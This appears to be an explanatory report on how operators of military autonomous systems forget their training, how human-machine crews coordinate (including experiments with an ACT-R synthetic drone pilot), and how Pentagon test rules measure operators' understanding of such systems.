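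Researchers can also train a language model directly on human behaviour. Centaur, trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted participants' choices well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) finds that Centaur reproduced the pattern of people's suboptimal choices in one decision task, but has no human-like memory limit, decay or interference. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour, not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. Accurate predictions for the job at hand might be enough for an engineer, but a new console differs from any past experiment, and without a mechanism the engineer has little basis for judging whether the predictions still apply.

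A simulation can reproduce a human result for the wrong reason, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) warns about simulated business decisions. Weakening a language model's memory seems to help in some areas. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that language models predict people's reading times better when researchers reduce the models' access to earlier words. ACT-R has included this kind of memory decay for decades, so combining it with a language model may work better than using a language model alone.

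Simulated people can also distort a test of the machine. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how the same kind of AI agents performed with simulated and real users. The agents gave wrong or incomplete answers in 31.4 percent of tasks with simulated users, but in 12.2 to 23.6 percent with real users, depending on the group. Developers who test a military system mainly with simulated operators could therefore spend time on faults that matter less with a real crew and miss some that matter more.

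## Predicting how fast operators forget their training

An operator who supervises a drone has to remember some of her training for months without using it. A pilot who flies by hand practises on every flight, but the operator takes the controls only when her drone fails. If it fails once every 200 flight hours and she supervises it for 20 hours a week, she takes over about every ten weeks. If engineers make failures ten times rarer, she takes over about once every two years. A more reliable drone therefore leaves her less prepared for the failures that remain, unless the service gives her refresher training. The service needs to know how fast the skill fades to decide how often to retrain her.

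### How much people forget

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a skill, went without practice and then took a test. It measured the loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A change of −1 means the average person now does worse than about 84 percent of the group did right after training.

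| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

People seem to forget less in two months than in one week, which is implausible for any single skill. The pattern probably appears because the studies with longer gaps taught different tasks. A training manager can't use this table to decide when to schedule refresher training.

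The comparison between tasks is more useful. Skill at cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, faded more (−1.15) than skill at physical ones (−0.75). Accuracy faded much more (−1.00) than speed (−0.32). An operator who takes over from a failing machine has to work out what is wrong and choose the right response, so her skill is probably among those that fade most. But 88 percent of the results came from laboratory studies, and few of the tasks resembled that job.

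The best current evidence is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. If training raised an operator from 40 to 90 percent correct, she would be down to about 65 percent after 6.5 months. A smaller review of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time since training. The rate evidently depends a lot on the skill and on how people learned it.

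### The Predictive Performance Equation

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Predictive Performance Equation to forecast when a particular person will need a refresher. It combines three well-established findings: people do better with more practice, do worse as time passes, and remember longer if they spread their practice out. Gluck, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, give a version that begins, like ACT-R's memory equations, with an activation:

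activation = (N + a)^0.1 × T^(−d)

N is the number of practice sessions, and a is a credit for experience from before the records began. Because the power is only 0.1, doubling the practice raises activation by just 7 percent. T is the average age of the sessions, with more weight on recent ones (each session's weight is proportional to its age to the power −0.6). The decay rate, d, depends on spacing:

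d = b + m × average of 1/ln(gap)

Each gap is the time between one session and the next. Longer gaps make the last term smaller, so the skill decays more slowly. The values of b and m differ from person to person. A final step turns activation into a predicted score between 0 and 1:

performance = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − activation)/s))

ACT-R uses the same curve for recalling a single fact, with τ and s in the same roles, but here it describes a whole skill.

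### One trainee's curve

Suppose the sergeant practises taking over a failed drone in four simulator sessions, a week apart. Her score is the share of takeovers she gets right, and the service's standard is 75 percent. This example uses the invented values a = 0, b = 0.1, m = 0.1, τ = 0.45 and s = 0.1, with time measured in days.

Her gaps are all seven days, so d = 0.1 + 0.1/ln 7 = 0.151. Ninety days after the last session, the four sessions are 90, 97, 104 and 111 days old, and T is 100.1. Her activation is 4^0.1 × 100.1^(−0.151) = 0.57, which gives a predicted score of 77 percent. The same calculation for other days, and for sessions a month apart, gives this table:

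| Days since last session | Sessions a week apart | Sessions a month apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 30 | 89% | 90% |
| 90 | 77% | 83% |
| 180 | 67% | 77% |
| 240 | 62% | 74% |
| 365 | 55% | 68% |

With weekly sessions, she falls below 75 percent after about 105 days, so she needs a refresher by then. With monthly sessions, she can wait about 216 days for a refresher, but her initial training takes ten weeks longer.

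These dates are very uncertain. If b were 0.12 instead of 0.10, the weekly trainee would need a refresher after 56 days instead of 105, and if it were 0.08, after 227. The standard matters just as much, since raising it to 90 percent would cut the 105 days to 26. *Prediction Intervals for Performance Prediction*, by Jastrzembski, Addis and colleagues, therefore adds intervals to the equation's single predicted scores. A cautious manager would schedule the refresher for the early end of the range.

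The laboratory estimates the values specific to each trainee from that person's past scores. Collins, Gluck and colleagues (2016), in *Using Prior Data to Inform Model Parameters in the Predictive Performance Equation*, report that an earlier version of the equation needed at least three scores per person. They got usable predictions from a single score by using learning and decay rates from previous students on the same task. This isn't possible for the first crews to use a new weapon, because there are no previous students.

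### Nursing students and a manikin

The equation's main field test involved cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which people also rarely use but must perform correctly without warning. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues recruited 475 nursing students at ten US schools for *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2020). A manikin with sensors scored their chest compressions and rescue breaths from 0 to 100, with 75 as the pass mark. Each student had four sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart.

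Before training in the fourth session, students who practised daily averaged 90 for compressions, compared with 81 for those who practised every three months. The follow-up, *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2022), found that the advantage of close spacing had disappeared by the next test, up to six months later. This is roughly what the equation's spacing term implies.

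The students then had refreshers for a year, either every three months, every six months, or on dates chosen by a program based on the equation. If a student's compression score wasn't yet reliably above 75, the program scheduled the next refresher for a week later. Otherwise it scheduled the refresher for when the score was predicted to fall to 75, or for six months later if that came first.

After the year, the personalised and three-month groups did about equally well on compressions, and both did better than the six-month group. Scores varied least in the personalised group. Its members averaged 3.28 sessions, compared with four in the three-month group and two in the six-month group. The program matched the three-month schedule on compressions with 18 percent fewer sessions, mainly by giving good performers fewer sessions. It did not take rescue breaths into account when choosing dates.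 Oermann and colleagues report that only the three-month schedule had a clear advantage over the six-month schedule on rescue breaths.

This is good evidence that the schedule works, but it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. Oermann and colleagues don't report the difference between predicted and actual scores, and a program that called people back somewhat too early would also have kept them above 75. Only 225 students finished the year, though most of those who left had graduated. The manikin's manufacturer funded the study, and some of the researchers had developed the equation. In *Combining Cognitive and Machine Learning Models to Mine CPR Training Histories*, Sense, Krusmark and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the data and modestly improved the predictions by training software to predict the equation's errors.

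Gluck and colleagues ran a stricter test by publishing individual forecasts for 35 German students about a year before the final session, so nobody could adjust the equation to fit the result. Their paper therefore can't show whether the forecasts were right, but the earlier sessions revealed two problems. The equation overestimated nearly everyone on the first test because its starting values came from a previous group that performed better. Its predictions were also more accurate when the researchers ignored the CPR course that the students had taken for their driving licences. The researchers knew roughly when each student had taken the course, but not how well the student had done. Military training records that list only dates may be just as unhelpful for prediction.

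### From resuscitation to drones

No published study appears to have tested the equation on operators of autonomous systems. Collins and colleagues cite earlier work with F-16 pilots, and Oermann and colleagues list projects on linguists, aircraft maintenance and surgery. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cognitive Technologies for Agile Performance Prediction and Adaptive, Personalized Learning* (2025), a research topic for universities, indicates that the laboratory is still working on such methods.

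CPR is a short, fixed procedure that a manikin can score automatically. In a takeover, the operator must first notice that something is wrong, and each failure may need a different response. Oermann and colleagues say the program works well where practice is rare, mistakes have serious consequences and scores are objective. Takeovers clearly meet the first two conditions, but a military service would have to develop objective scoring.

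Skills that people use at work should also fade more slowly than skills they only learned in class. In *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses*, general-care nurses' knowledge scores were higher at the first reassessment interval than at later ones, while critical-care nurses' scores did not differ significantly. The study's design can't show how individual nurses' skills changed. Still, an operator whose drone almost never fails is more like the general-care nurse, so a refresher interval that suits crews with an unreliable early model could be too long for crews with a more reliable successor.

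### Test after the longest gap

All the nursing students held a current certificate in basic life support when they joined the study, but on their first test the four groups averaged between 55 and 62 for compressions and between 16 and 23 for rescue breaths. The certificate was therefore a poor guide to how well they could perform that day. Forgetting may not explain the whole shortfall, because some students may never have been good enough to score 75 on this manikin.

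A tester who examines drone crews the day after training could be misled in the same way. Suppose a service plans refreshers every six months, but deployments can delay them by two more. The requirement might be that operators shall perform a takeover correctly on the first attempt in at least 90 percent of cases, 240 days after they last practised it. In the worked example, the weekly trainee would score 99 percent the day after training but only 62 percent after 240 days, so testing her the day after training would not reveal that she falls short of the requirement. The program office could then shorten the interval between refreshers, space the initial sessions further apart, or display the procedure on the screen when the drone fails.

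The words "on the first attempt" matter because people relearn quickly. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. A warm-up session or an average over ten attempts would include relearning in the score. Taking the test also refreshes a crew's skills, so testers need different crews for each gap between training and test.

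Program managers may not be able to wait eight months for a result. If the system is already in service, testers can use training records to find crews who have gone a long time without training, though they should check that those crews are otherwise typical. For a new system, they could test some crews after 30 days and others after 90, then use the equation to estimate the result at 240 days. They should confirm that estimate with crews who have actually waited 240 days, because a small error in the decay rate can move the predicted date by months.

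### When an update makes the operator's knowledge wrong

A software update can make an operator's training wrong overnight, but forgetting models assume that the training was correct and is slowly fading. Suppose the sergeant has learned that her drone climbs before it turns for home after losing its link, and an update makes it turn at once. If she practised yesterday, the equation still predicts a score of 99 percent because it has no term for a change in the machine, but she will clear the wrong airspace.

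Forgetting the drone's old behaviour might even help her here, because she may look up what the drone will do if she isn't sure, but has no reason to if she remembers the old behaviour clearly. Old learning can also disrupt new learning, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. She may read the update notice, understand it, and still act on the old rule when the link drops.

A modeller could reset the operator's practice count for the changed behaviour to zero. That treats the operator as a novice, which is probably too optimistic, because a novice has no old habit to suppress. ACT-R could represent the old and new versions as competing facts, but the modeller would need data on how often operators recall the old one.

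In Arthur and colleagues' review, people lost far more skill when the test conditions differed from those in training (−2.07) than when they were the same (−0.94). This is the review's closest evidence on operators whose machine behaves differently than it did in training, but it is weak evidence, because the first figure comes from only four results and a different room was enough to count as a difference.

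Scheduling refreshers by calendar won't solve the problem either. If developers update the software every six weeks, two updates will arrive within the sergeant's 105 days, so each update has to trigger training. Before release, engineers could list every behaviour that an operator might now predict wrongly, and trainers could have operators practise those cases instead of only reading about them. Engineers who retrain a neural network may not be able to write such a list, and would have to run the old and new versions through the same scenarios and look for differences.

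The matching requirement might be that after an update, operators trained on the previous version shall respond correctly to at least 95 percent (an invented figure) of situations where the new behaviour requires a different action. Testers should also run the same situations with people who learned only the new version. If the newcomers pass and the experienced operators fail, the new behaviour is learnable and the old habit probably caused the failures. Testing only newly trained crews would miss this problem, even though most people who receive an update have used the old version.

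## Team cognition: the experiments with a synthetic drone pilot

Team cognition is how a team, as opposed to one member, holds knowledge, shares information and makes decisions. A crew whose members all remember their training can still fail if one doesn't tell another something important. Researchers have explained team cognition in three ways, each of which would lead testers to measure different things. The most direct evidence on teams that include a machine comes from experiments in which a program flew a simulated drone with two human crewmates.

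### Three accounts of team cognition

A three-person drone crew might have a navigator who plans the route, a pilot who flies the aircraft, and a photographer who works the camera, which needs a suitable altitude and speed at each target.

In the early 1990s, Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse argued that such a crew works well when its members have shared mental models, or similar internal pictures of the equipment, the task and each other's jobs. A pilot who knows how low the aircraft must fly for a photograph can descend before anyone asks. A tester would question each member separately and compare the answers with each other and with an expert's, because the members may agree on a wrong answer. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, add that sharing information is not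 enough, since two people can interpret it differently.

Daniel Wegner, who studied how couples remember things, proposed the theory of transactive memory in the 1980s. It holds that team members can know different things as long as each knows who knows what. The pilot doesn't have to understand the camera but must know that the photographer does. A tester would ask each member who knows which facts, or give the team an unusual problem and see whether members take their questions to the right person.

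Nancy Cooke and her colleagues' theory of interactive team cognition holds that team cognition lies in the communication itself. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, argue that a team with well-distributed knowledge will probably still fail if its members don't coordinate. Under this theory, a tester would record who told whom what, and when, during a mission. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) gives a milder version, in which team cognition includes both communication and overlapping knowledge.

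### A program in the pilot's seat

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the synthetic pilot in ACT-R, the architecture that simulates human memory. The pilot had about 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, which made it one of the largest cognitive models ever built. Its crewmates communicated with it by text chat. Because it misinterpreted much ordinary chat, the researchers gave the crewmates message templates.

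Cooke and colleagues compared 30 teams that each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right moments. The navigators and photographers were all recruits new to the task.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
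|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing score | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The first three scores start at 1,000 and lose points for faults. The mission score depends mainly on how quickly the team takes good photographs. The target processing score loses a point for every second the drone spends near a target and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph.

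McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that the synthetic teams performed as well as the novice teams at the mission level but processed targets less efficiently. The 46-point gap in efficiency is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at each target, or one more spoiled photograph in about every four. The synthetic teams' higher mission score could be due to chance, and ten teams of each kind are too few to show that the two were equally good. The experimenter's teams improved with practice, while the synthetic teams got worse.

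Part of the program's trouble was that it was unreliable. In four missions it stopped interacting with its crewmates, even when they wrote to it correctly and on time, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Its own scores also varied about three times as much as the novices'.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple software agents as crewmates, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, well above the human novices. It scored 608 with a human crew, so a program office that accepted it on the earlier results would have overestimated how well it performed with people.

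### What failed in coordination

The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed but was poor at anticipating its crewmates' needs. Synthetic teams averaged 15 status updates, such as a pilot's message giving the current altitude, compared with 19 in novice teams and 26 in the experimenter's teams. In novice teams, questions about each other's status fell from 14 in the first mission to seven in the last, probably because members learned to offer information before anyone asked. In synthetic teams, the number stayed between five and six.

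Cooke and colleagues' averages only partly support their description of the synthetic teams as pulling information from each other more than pushing it. The synthetic teams asked fewer questions and gave fewer updates than the other teams, so they seem to have communicated less in general. They repeated requests more often, though still rarely. The experimenter's teams asked the most questions, so asking isn't a sign of a bad crew. The experimenter's questions were useful because they came when the answers would help with the next target.

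People might also coordinate badly with a pilot simply because they believe it is a machine. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave 20 teams a human pilot but told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. Those teams made more suggestions (696 compared with 511) and liked their pilot more, but average mission scores were almost identical (256 and 259). A later analysis found that they also planned less and processed targets less efficiently, so belief may explain part of the program's shortfall. The experiment can't show how much, because 90 percent of the navigators and photographers in those teams later said they had suspected the pilot was human, though the question was leading.

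These failures suggest requirements that a designer can build to, illustrated here with invented numbers. In at least 95 percent of cases, the pilot shall send the photographer the planned altitude and speed at least 30 seconds before reaching each target, without being asked. If the navigator hasn't sent the next target by a set time, the pilot shall ask for it. No more than one in ten of the pilot's messages shall be irrelevant to the recipient, since otherwise a designer could pass by making the pilot send everything to everyone. A separate monitor shall warn the crew within ten seconds if the pilot program freezes, because a frozen program can't send the warning itself. Testers should check these requirements with ordinary crews who write in their own words.

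### Scoring communication

Cooke and colleagues score coordination from the timing of three events at each target. The navigator gives information about the target (I), the pilot and photographer negotiate altitude and speed (N), and the photographer gives feedback that the photograph is good (F). The coordination score is

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

Suppose the navigator describes a bridge at 0 seconds, the other two agree on an altitude at 60 seconds and the photographer confirms the picture at 120 seconds. Then κ is 120/60 = 2. If the navigator's information arrives at 90 seconds instead, κ is 30/60 = 0.5. Any score below 1 means the information came too late to guide the negotiation.

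The score does not measure speed, so a team that takes twice as long over every step still gets 2. The score also depends on how the crew communicates. When Cooke and colleagues compared ten teams that used text with ten that used voice, the text teams had significantly lower coordination scores but not significantly lower mission scores. A threshold based on voice crews would therefore be wrong for crews that use text.

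Another of the group's measures uses the timing of messages rather than their content. Software records whether each member sent anything in each minute and finds when the same pattern recurs. Determinism is the percentage of these recurrences that belong to longer repeated sequences, so a high figure means the team communicates predictably. In three sample missions, it was 52 percent for a synthetic team, 34 percent for a novice team and 47 percent for an experimenter's team. The researchers conclude that good teams fall in the middle, regular enough to be dependable but flexible enough to adapt.

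That is plausible, but determinism would be a poor pass criterion because the gap between 47 and 52 percent is small and a team scores as predictable when everyone is silent. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* covers the vehicle and its controls as well as the messages. Synthetic teams adjusted all three less when conditions changed. Novice teams adjusted the controls and the vehicle more but their communication less, and they coped no better with unexpected events, which suggests that a crew has to change how it communicates as well as how it flies.

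Such measures may be more useful as alarms. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* presents one that works in real time and applies it to four unplanned failures of the autonomy. An instructor who sees a sudden change in the pattern could then check what the crew is doing.

### Injected failures

In a later experiment, the researchers replaced the program with a trained experimenter who imitated it from another room. Teams flew ten missions. The researchers made displays show wrong data, made the supposed machine pilot malfunction and, in the last mission, staged a cyber-attack. As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot failures, and they did poorly against the attack. Practice with a machine that usually works evidently doesn't teach a crew to handle its failures, although the later failures may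 also have been harder.

A further analysis found that the best teams adapted their communication to the complexity of the failure. In *Dynamical Analysis and Modeling of Team Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Grimm used two experiments of this type to measure resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to a sudden change and stay effective. A requirement could likewise specify how soon after a failure the crew must be taking good photographs again.

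In *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) used an imitated agent and found that trust was lower in teams that performed badly. This doesn't show that distrust caused the poor performance, because a team whose pilot keeps failing has good reason to trust it less.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original comparison with a working autonomous pilot in 2025 or 2026. A 2026 review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reports the same rigidity and lack of anticipation in human-autonomy teams, but it relies on research with remotely piloted aircraft, so it isn't independent confirmation. A repeat would be worthwhile because current language models handle free text far better than the ACT-R pilot did. If a crew whose pilot used one of these models still received information late, poor language comprehension could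 no longer be the main explanation.

### Mapping what each person needs to know

An experiment can show that information arrived late, but a designer must know in advance who will need it. *Human centric systems engineering* (Thoms, 2009) offers a way to work this out on paper. Thoms, an engineer at BAE Systems, wrote it as a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath.

Thoms draws a diagram of each person's "cognitive focus" with three parts: awareness (perceiving the situation), understanding (working out what it means) and deliberation (choosing what to do). Arrows show what information enters, passes between the parts and leaves. Thoms then connects each person's outputs to the inputs of whoever uses them to form one model of the whole crew. Finally, the engineer adds the new machine and looks for information that someone needs but no longer gets.

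The first case was submarine tracking in the Royal Navy. On older Type 42 destroyers, seven people did the job. Sonar operators and a chief petty officer updated the picture by hand on a chart table and discussed what each submarine was doing, within earshot of the officer in charge. Type 23 frigates used more automation and only three people for the job. A sonar controller passed contacts to the combat system, which displayed them to a supervisor and a director.

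The joined diagram showed that some information was lost before it reached the crew. The display kept only a few recent positions for each submarine and left out wrecks and other features of the seabed. The crew had to remember a submarine's longer-term behaviour, and fewer people were there to notice anything odd. These gaps matched faults that a military specialist had observed in service. Crews were slower to recognise that a submarine had changed its behaviour, and a director who turned to deal with an air attack could miss part of what the submarine did.

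Thoms proposed that the display should show seabed features, a longer history of each track, and a "furthest-on circle" around the last known position of a lost submarine, which the older crews had maintained by hand. The circle's radius is the submarine's top speed multiplied by the time since the last contact, so a submarine with a top speed of 20 knots that has been lost for 15 minutes is within five nautical miles of that position. A tester could hide a simulated submarine for 15 minutes, distract the director, and count how many crews still search the right area.

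This analysis was made in hindsight, though Thoms calls it a prediction of known problems. Thoms had already worked on a study of the system, and the expert for the case was Thoms's father, a retired naval anti-submarine instructor. When a reviewer called the proposed improvements obvious, Thoms asked why nobody had made them when the automation was introduced. That is a fair defence of using the method as a checklist, but not of using it to discover unknown faults.

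In the second case, researchers had developed an algorithm that assigns a fleet's fighter aircraft to incoming threats, and engineers planned to give it to the fighter controller, who directs the pilots. Thoms modelled seven roles and concluded that the algorithm should go to an officer two levels higher, who already decided when the fleet needed a new plan. Several other people also needed to understand the algorithm's plan in order to do their own jobs.

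This produced requirements that the algorithm alone did not meet. The crew should be able to fast-forward through a proposed plan, see its chance of success and know which events would call for a new one. During the battle, the display should show the plan over actual events. The algorithm also relied on a table of how likely each type of aircraft was to defeat each type of opponent. Thoms wanted officers to keep updating this table themselves so that they would not lose the tactical knowledge behind it.

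A separate human factors team studied the same algorithm but concentrated on the fighter controller's screen. It suggested displaying only the first two legs of each aircraft's route, which Thoms thought would have stopped officers from seeing their later options. The comparison favours Thoms's method, but Thoms made the comparison, and the other team had accepted the role that the engineers gave it. Thoms's analysis took 15 days and led the project to move the algorithm away from the fighter controller. By the end of the thesis, however, nobody had tested the new design with a crew, and only Thoms had used the method.

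The diagrams contain no times or error rates, so a tester can't derive a pass mark from them. They do supply a list of every message that matters, which the drone experimenters took for granted. A tester could set a deadline for the message each arrow represents, then measure it as Cooke and colleagues measured messages between the navigator, pilot and photographer.

### Weighing the three accounts

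The teams with the experimenter as pilot are the strongest evidence for interactive team cognition. Their navigators and photographers were as new to the task as those on the other teams, yet the teams scored 398, compared with 249 for the novice teams. But the experimenter also flew better and knew what the others needed, so the result doesn't separate the effect of good communication from that of the knowledge that made it possible.

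Cooke and colleagues' experiment with the supposedly synthetic pilot offers a cleaner comparison. Mission scores rose from 174 in the first mission to 268 in the last, but members' knowledge of how concepts such as altitude and shutter speed are related did not become significantly more alike or more accurate. This suggests that teams can improve without sharing more knowledge. However, the knowledge test was weak because the researchers mistakenly duplicated one term and left out another. It also covered only the task, not what teammates needed from each other.

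Other research supports the theory of shared mental models. In 2000, John Mathieu and colleagues reported that among 56 pairs of students flying a simulated fighter, those with more similar mental models performed better. The way the pairs worked together, including how they communicated, accounted for the link. Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies in 2010 and found that team cognition, mostly measured as knowledge, helped predict performance even after they allowed for the team's behaviour and motivation. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that a team's cognition is just its interaction.

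The classic evidence for transactive memory is a 1995 experiment by Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote, in which groups learned to assemble radios. Groups that trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors than groups whose members had trained separately. The drone experiments didn't measure who knew what, but the transactive memory account fits the synthetic pilot's main failing, which was that it didn't keep track of what its crewmates still needed to know.

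Humr and colleagues argue that machines can't yet share awareness with people, partly because they can't reason about what would have happened under different circumstances. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and current language models can answer many such questions. A tester doesn't have to settle the matter, because the photographer needs the right altitude in time whether or not the synthetic pilot is aware of anything.

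The evidence best fits a combination in which knowledge improves performance largely by improving communication. Testers should therefore judge whether a crew passes by its communication during the mission, and use knowledge tests to find out why a crew failed. If the pilot sends the altitude late, a few questions can show whether the pilot didn't know the photographer needed it, or knew but was too busy to send it on time.

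### Do team measures add to individual ones?

Measuring a team costs more than measuring its members, so a program office will want to know whether team measures predict mission success any better. In the main drone experiment, someone looking only at the pilots' own scores would have expected the synthetic teams to do clearly worse than the novice teams. The two groups' teamwork ratings were level, which is closer to the mission scores. But this comparison rests on only three averages, and the raters scored each team after it had photographed the target, so success may have influenced their ratings. The two raters also agreed only moderately.

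Measures that are easier to collect, such as message counts and members' own ratings of team cognition, can mislead. In the earlier experiment, teams that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower, perhaps because teams in trouble have more to discuss. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, found that perceived team cognition did not predict performance in a simulated emergency. All-human teams rated their team cognition highest but performed worse than teams that included AI.

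Research on groups in general is divided over how well members' intelligence predicts group performance. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that a group's results on varied tasks predicted its performance on a new task better than its members' average intelligence did. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Neither study involved trained crews with specialised roles, for whom the timing of messages probably matters more.

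A direct test would measure each member alone, measure the team's communication in one mission, and then predict the team's score in a later mission with and without the communication data. Suppose individual scores explain 30 percent of the variation between teams and communication explains another 10 percent. Researchers would need about 50 teams, five times as many as flew with the synthetic pilot, for an 80 percent chance of detecting communication's added contribution.

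## The Pentagon's test rules and how they measure the operator's understanding

A program office has to satisfy the Pentagon's test rules, which now cover the operator's understanding of the machine. The Department of Defense set out most of these rules in Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024 and governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual lists what testers must evaluate but largely lets them choose how to measure it. Many of the usual instruments are questionnaires, and an operator can sincerely report that she understands a machine when she doesn't.

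### What testers have to evaluate

Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both within its normal operating range and when it "exits the expected performance envelope". They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react before it harms the mission.

The sergeant, for example, should be able to predict what her drone will do if it loses its radio link, and have some idea of what it will do if an enemy is also jamming its satellite navigation. If the drone then turns towards a border it should not cross, she has to notice the turn, realise that it is wrong and take over in time. Testers have to measure prediction and reaction separately, because one operator may predict a fault perfectly in a classroom but overlook it on a busy screen, while another may be taken by surprise and still react well.

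Under these rules, Patriot's testers would have had to find out whether crews could recognise a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as a missile. The Department of Defense manual also requires test strategies to include simulations of rare and dangerous conditions, which would include such errors. Each strategy must explain how testers will evaluate the human-machine team.

Some of the manual's definitions are less helpful. It defines response time as how quickly the system responds to the user, although in a Patriot battery the user's own response time matters more, and workload as how much work the system can handle. The manual elsewhere counts the human as part of the system, but a tester who read these definitions narrowly could report both figures without measuring the operator. Testers must also evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system".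 The Patriot crews of 2003 were very confident in their system. A test of calibrated trust would check whether the system's performance justified that confidence.

The manual sets no numerical thresholds for these measures. If operators correctly predict the drone's behaviour 70 percent of the time, the manual gives no basis for calling that a pass or a failure. A single threshold is unlikely to suit both a minesweeper and a missile battery, so it is reasonable to leave the choice to each program. But if a program office never writes a threshold into its requirements, its tests will measure how well operators understand the system without showing whether they understand it well enough.

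The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which includes large language models. The Department of Defense plans to add them when test procedures mature. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the most advanced commercial models to reach national security staff "without delay". Users will probably find a language model harder to predict than an image classifier, because it can respond to the same request in many ways. Testers can still apply the manual's questions to such a system, but the manual doesn't require them to.

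### The weapons directive on interfaces and training

Armed systems also come under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, a phrase whose meaning lawyers and diplomats dispute. Its rules on interfaces are more concrete. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

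A tester can turn these rules into questions with right answers. For example, they could show Patriot crews the situation the tactical director faced before the F/A-18 shootdown and ask what will happen when the first launcher becomes ready. If many trained crews answer wrongly, the interface is not readily understandable.

The directive requires each service to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and tactics. Each service must also review that training periodically, so that operators understand what the autonomy can and can't do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. A course certificate is weak evidence of understanding, as the certified nursing students' poor first scores showed.

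The directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty human-machine interaction, so a program manager can't dismiss a wrongful engagement as the operator's mistake and report that the weapon worked. The Department of Defense also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy, but the directive doesn't mention equivalent thresholds for operators' understanding.

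Before the services field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This review, the strictest check, doesn't apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other materiel. A Patriot battery that protects a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt. The general rules on testing, training and interfaces still apply to it, but the exemption covers the kind of weapon whose operators have the least time to think. The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems such as the sergeant's surveillance drone, though the test manual does.

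The directive also doesn't require testers to check whether experienced operators still predict the machine correctly after a software update. Developers have to test changes made after the initial operational test to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features, but a program office could do this and still release an update that makes the sergeant clear the wrong airspace.

### Revisions and staff cuts

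In its memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. No new version appears to have become public by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. The test manual doesn't appear to have changed either.

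It is hard to tell how an update would affect tests of operators. The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which testers can't establish without an operator. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the department would prevent friendly fire under the new directive. Gallego was concerned that a revision might shorten testing or limit operators' ability to exercise judgement, although nobody outside the government had seen a draft at that point. Tests of operators would be an obvious thing to cut from a shortened schedule because they need crews, trainers and weeks of preparation.

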